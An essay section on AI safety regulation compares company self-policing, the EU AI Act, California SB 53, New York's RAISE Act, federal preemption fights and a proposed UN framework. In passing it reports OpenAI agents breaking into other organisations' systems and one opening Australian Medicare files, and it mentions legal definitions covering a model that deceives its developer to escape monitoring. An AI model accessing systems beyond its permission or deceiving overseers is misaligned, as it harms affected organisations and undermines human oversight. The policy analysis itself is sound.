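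The best argument for self-policing is that the companies know more than any regulator and can change their methods faster. As the National Law Review article notes, rules that prescribe every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete. For example, a law written in 2023 might still require the early tests of hacking ability that UK AISI ran in a chat window.

Companies that regulate themselves still have to obey general law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of several leading AI companies, which lawyers expect to compel testimony and documents from executives. The FTC could treat a broken safety promise as deception, but only if the promise was specific enough for someone to prove the company broke it.

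The Accord's main promises are not specific. A former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, examines the Accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers of controls. The former official writes that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that such a statement is false. The companies used "will" only for their promise to meet regularly. By law, a CFIUS agreement must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

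The deadlines that the companies accepted on 3 December are easier to check, since a company either has an external auditor by the end of the month or doesn't. But it doesn't have to publish the auditor's findings, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

OpenAI had resisted regulation, but it asked for binding rules on 9 September 2026, after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do. OpenAI wants these requirements to cover testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reports, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. OpenAI also said it would support state laws until Congress acted.

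Binding rules could remove much of the reward for releasing a model early, because competitors would have to do the same safety work. Kerry, the former acting commerce secretary, would go further than OpenAI. He wants Congress to fund reviews of the most advanced models, require reasonable care from companies whose AI systems can seriously affect people, and add rules on transparency and privacy.

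Kerry calls fears for innovation "overblown" because many firms already have good internal practices. This is only a partial answer, because the practices companies adopted voluntarily were probably the less burdensome ones, and we can learn little from them about how burdensome a compulsory two-month delay would be. A national law may also slow the developers it covers while a foreign competitor catches up.

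### Laws that already apply

Several governments have already turned parts of the summit promises into legal duties. The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Developers can choose to sign the code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the Act, so Meta must show in some other way that it complies. The Paris Call, by contrast, places no duty on a company that stays out.

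The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code asks each developer for a framework much like those promised at Seoul, plus an estimate of when its models will reach the next level of risk. The developer must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, and must identify and analyse the model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable before the release. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

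California's SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU code similarly calls for a log of how and why a framework has changed. Both rules would make it riskier to weaken a commitment quietly, as Zhu found several companies had done. But SB 53 still lets companies choose their own thresholds and weaken them openly.

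| Law | Who must comply | Tests and reports | Largest fine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Tests of each model, including attempts to make it misbehave; reports of serious incidents to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in annual revenue | A published framework and risk assessments; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
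| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. OpenAI's *public policy agenda* describes it, like the California and New York laws, as emphasising transparency and public reporting on catastrophic risks. None of the laws in the table originally required an outside audit of every large developer. On 9 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits. OpenAI endorsed both.

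These laws regulate how developers guard a model more than who may use it. The EU Act requires developers to protect their most advanced models against theft, and California law requires a company's framework to explain how the company secures unreleased weights. Neither law lists approved customers. However, the Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power no summit text gives anyone.

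The size of the fines also matters. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would gain $200 million by skipping a required safety step and releasing a model two months early (both figures are invented). A single California fine of $1 million would not change its decision, even if the fine were certain. The largest EU fine would be $600 million, which would make the early release unprofitable if the chance of paying it were more than one in three. California's law probably works better through publicity and whistleblower protections than through fines.

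A regulator also needs staff who can recognise a violation. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit and urged the Commission to recruit as quickly as UK AISI had. They expected the strictest duties to apply to only 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵-operation threshold within a few years. That would spread the unit's staff thinly across many models no longer at the frontier.

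### What counts as an incident

A reporting deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control that causes death or injury and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

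The incident in which an OpenAI agent opened Medicare files in Australia would probably not have met this definition, since nobody is known to have been physically harmed. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to warn Australia. The 15 days to report would have started when OpenAI discovered the incident in August, although the agent opened the files in June.

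For anyone concerned about the spread of advanced AI, SB 53's limited coverage of stolen weights is a bigger omission. It counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then the thief may have made many copies. The EU code is much stricter, giving developers five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

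The code's signatories also recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That may reassure company lawyers who worry that a report will be used as evidence against the company, although a victim can still use the facts in it.

### Washington against the states

The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to override, or "preempt", state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

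In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

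A legal challenge can still put pressure on a state. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC says the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

The most serious federal proposal combines new duties for AI developers with preemption of state law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the draft, which the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would get $300 million over three years, an annual average of five to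 ten times its 2025 budget. In return, states would be barred for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills and introduced the safety part, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. Congress had not passed a law overriding the state laws by the end of November, so they stand.

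Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in that month's midterm elections, which changed the bill's prospects. Trahan is rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Trump could veto the result, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

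Trahan calls her approach "floor preemption". If the final law kept the June draft's 15-day deadline for incident reports, a full override would lengthen New York's deadline from three days to 15, while a floor would leave it at three. It would be harder to compare a law that requires a report within three days, but only after a death, with one that allows 15 days but also covers stolen weights. Somebody would have to decide which is more protective, and companies would probably take the question to court.

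The debate does not split along party lines. At a Washington event on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, attacked the three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, replied that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. That is a good argument for a single standard, but it supports a strict standard as much as a lenient one.

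### Rules that cross borders

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. In a video message, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had now signed the Paris Call. He argued that accepting its principles should be a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX.

Making the promises a condition of market access would let countries without frontier developers put pressure on those that have them. A company can decline to sign a declaration with little consequence, but few would willingly lose the whole European market. The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade ban put similar pressure on countries that stayed out.

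Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, says that her government must be able to cut off an AI service in an emergency as a condition of buying it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. She also thinks that a developer should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. An off switch is more specific than most of the Paris Call, and a buyer can test whether it works.

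Macron's condition would be hard to apply because the Paris principles are loose. A developer could sign, decide that independent evaluation was not "appropriate" for its model, and keep its customers. The French safety organisation CeSIA says the Call lacks effective enforcement, Stanciuc reports, and the text contains no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement also gave no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. Even the signatories, then, may not want a common condition.

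A government that shuts out a model also loses the use of it. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports that Macron pleaded with the United States in June not to keep its best AI to itself. By threatening to shut out models, he would be threatening to refuse some of the ones he had asked for. The threat is more believable from the whole EU than from France, and hardly believable from Barbados alone. It has little force against a developer that gives away its weights and earns nothing in the countries making the threat.

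At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked governments for a framework "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot carry them out alone, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

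The case for a common framework is that governments competing for AI investment may otherwise undercut one another's safety rules. Guterres warns of such a race to the bottom in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He wants countries to use comparable assessments and common terms and to share lessons from serious incidents, but not to have identical laws. Some governments would also need practical help. According to figures Gill cited in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

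OpenAI wants something similar. Sam Altman told the G7 in June that countries needed an international forum to set testing standards, and in September his company called compatible international standards increasingly necessary. A company that sells worldwide would save money if one set of tests satisfied every regulator.

A framework that isn't a treaty cannot compel a government to join or a company to obey. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and no named donors for the $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed to help countries build their AI capacity. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. 32 states and the European Commission support a separate Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models, so there is some demand for common rules, mostly from countries that don't build the leading models.

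### Who gets to write the rules

Critics complain that leading companies use the summits to shape rules in their own favour, and that the people who would live under those rules are absent.

Both complaints date from Bletchley Park. Only companies with the largest models received invitations, which annoyed executives of medium-sized technology firms, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the table, welcomed the promises on testing but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Civil society groups asked governments to prioritize harms AI was already causing, and trade unions made a similar appeal.

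Hosts have since invited more companies and countries. The working lunch at Évian included Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI and other smaller developers, and France invited Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea to parts of the summit. Guterres says that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. But being invited to comment on a text gives a country much less influence than helping to draft it, and Mottley complained at Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them.

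Some people who want less regulation also suspect the companies' motives. Critics close to the White House say that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned that safety rules could become a "moat" against competition. OpenAI replies that the rules should apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models and not restrict open models.

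Whether the critics are right depends partly on which companies a law covers. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $2 million every six months. The yearly cost would be 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year, 0.8% for one earning $500 million and 40% for a start-up earning $10 million. A revenue threshold such as the one in the June draft would exempt the start-up. But the start-up might have built the flaw-finding model, which would be just as dangerous as if a large company had built it.

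OpenAI wants the rules to depend on a model's abilities rather than company size, which would close this gap but impose the 40% cost. A government could avoid both problems by covering every dangerous model and paying for small developers' audits, but none of the main proposals does this.

The moat objection applies at least as much to self-policing. Under the Accord, six large companies meet to write standards, and nobody outside has a right to see a draft. Congress at least holds hearings, where AI Now or a small developer can object. Outsiders can ignore a voluntary standard, but they may lose that advantage if customers or courts begin to treat it as the norm.

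Companies have responded differently to the complaint about exclusion. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Brad Smith of Microsoft said in Bridgetown that AI needs to spread faster in the global South. Faster spread would give poorer countries more AI, but not necessarily the control over it that Mottley wants.

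### Which failures each option fixes

The table compares how the four options would deal with a company that refuses to take part, a broken promise, a late incident report and a developer based abroad.

| Option | Refusal to take part | Broken promise | Late incident report | Developer in another country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-policing | Bad publicity at most | Possible FTC action if the promise was specific | No deadline to enforce | No power over it |
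| National law | The company must comply if the law covers it | Fines, and withdrawal from the market in the EU | Fines, if the event meets the definition | Some power if it does business in the country |
| Market access | Loss of customers in participating countries | Loss of access, if anyone checks | Prompt notice could be a condition of sale | Some power if it needs the customers |
| Shared framework | Governments can stay out, along with their companies | Depends on each country's law | Common procedures could speed up warnings | Depends on its own government |

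National law works best against a domestic company that refuses to sign or breaks its promises. It could also prevent some late reports to foreign victims, because the United States could require OpenAI to warn any affected government. Australia would find it harder to enforce such a rule against a company whose staff and records are in California.

No single country's law can make another government take part, or control a foreign developer that doesn't need customers in that country. If Z.ai released its next model's weights without even a two-week delay, American or European regulators could not recall the copies by fining it. A Chinese law could forbid the release beforehand, but only if the Chinese government wanted such a law.
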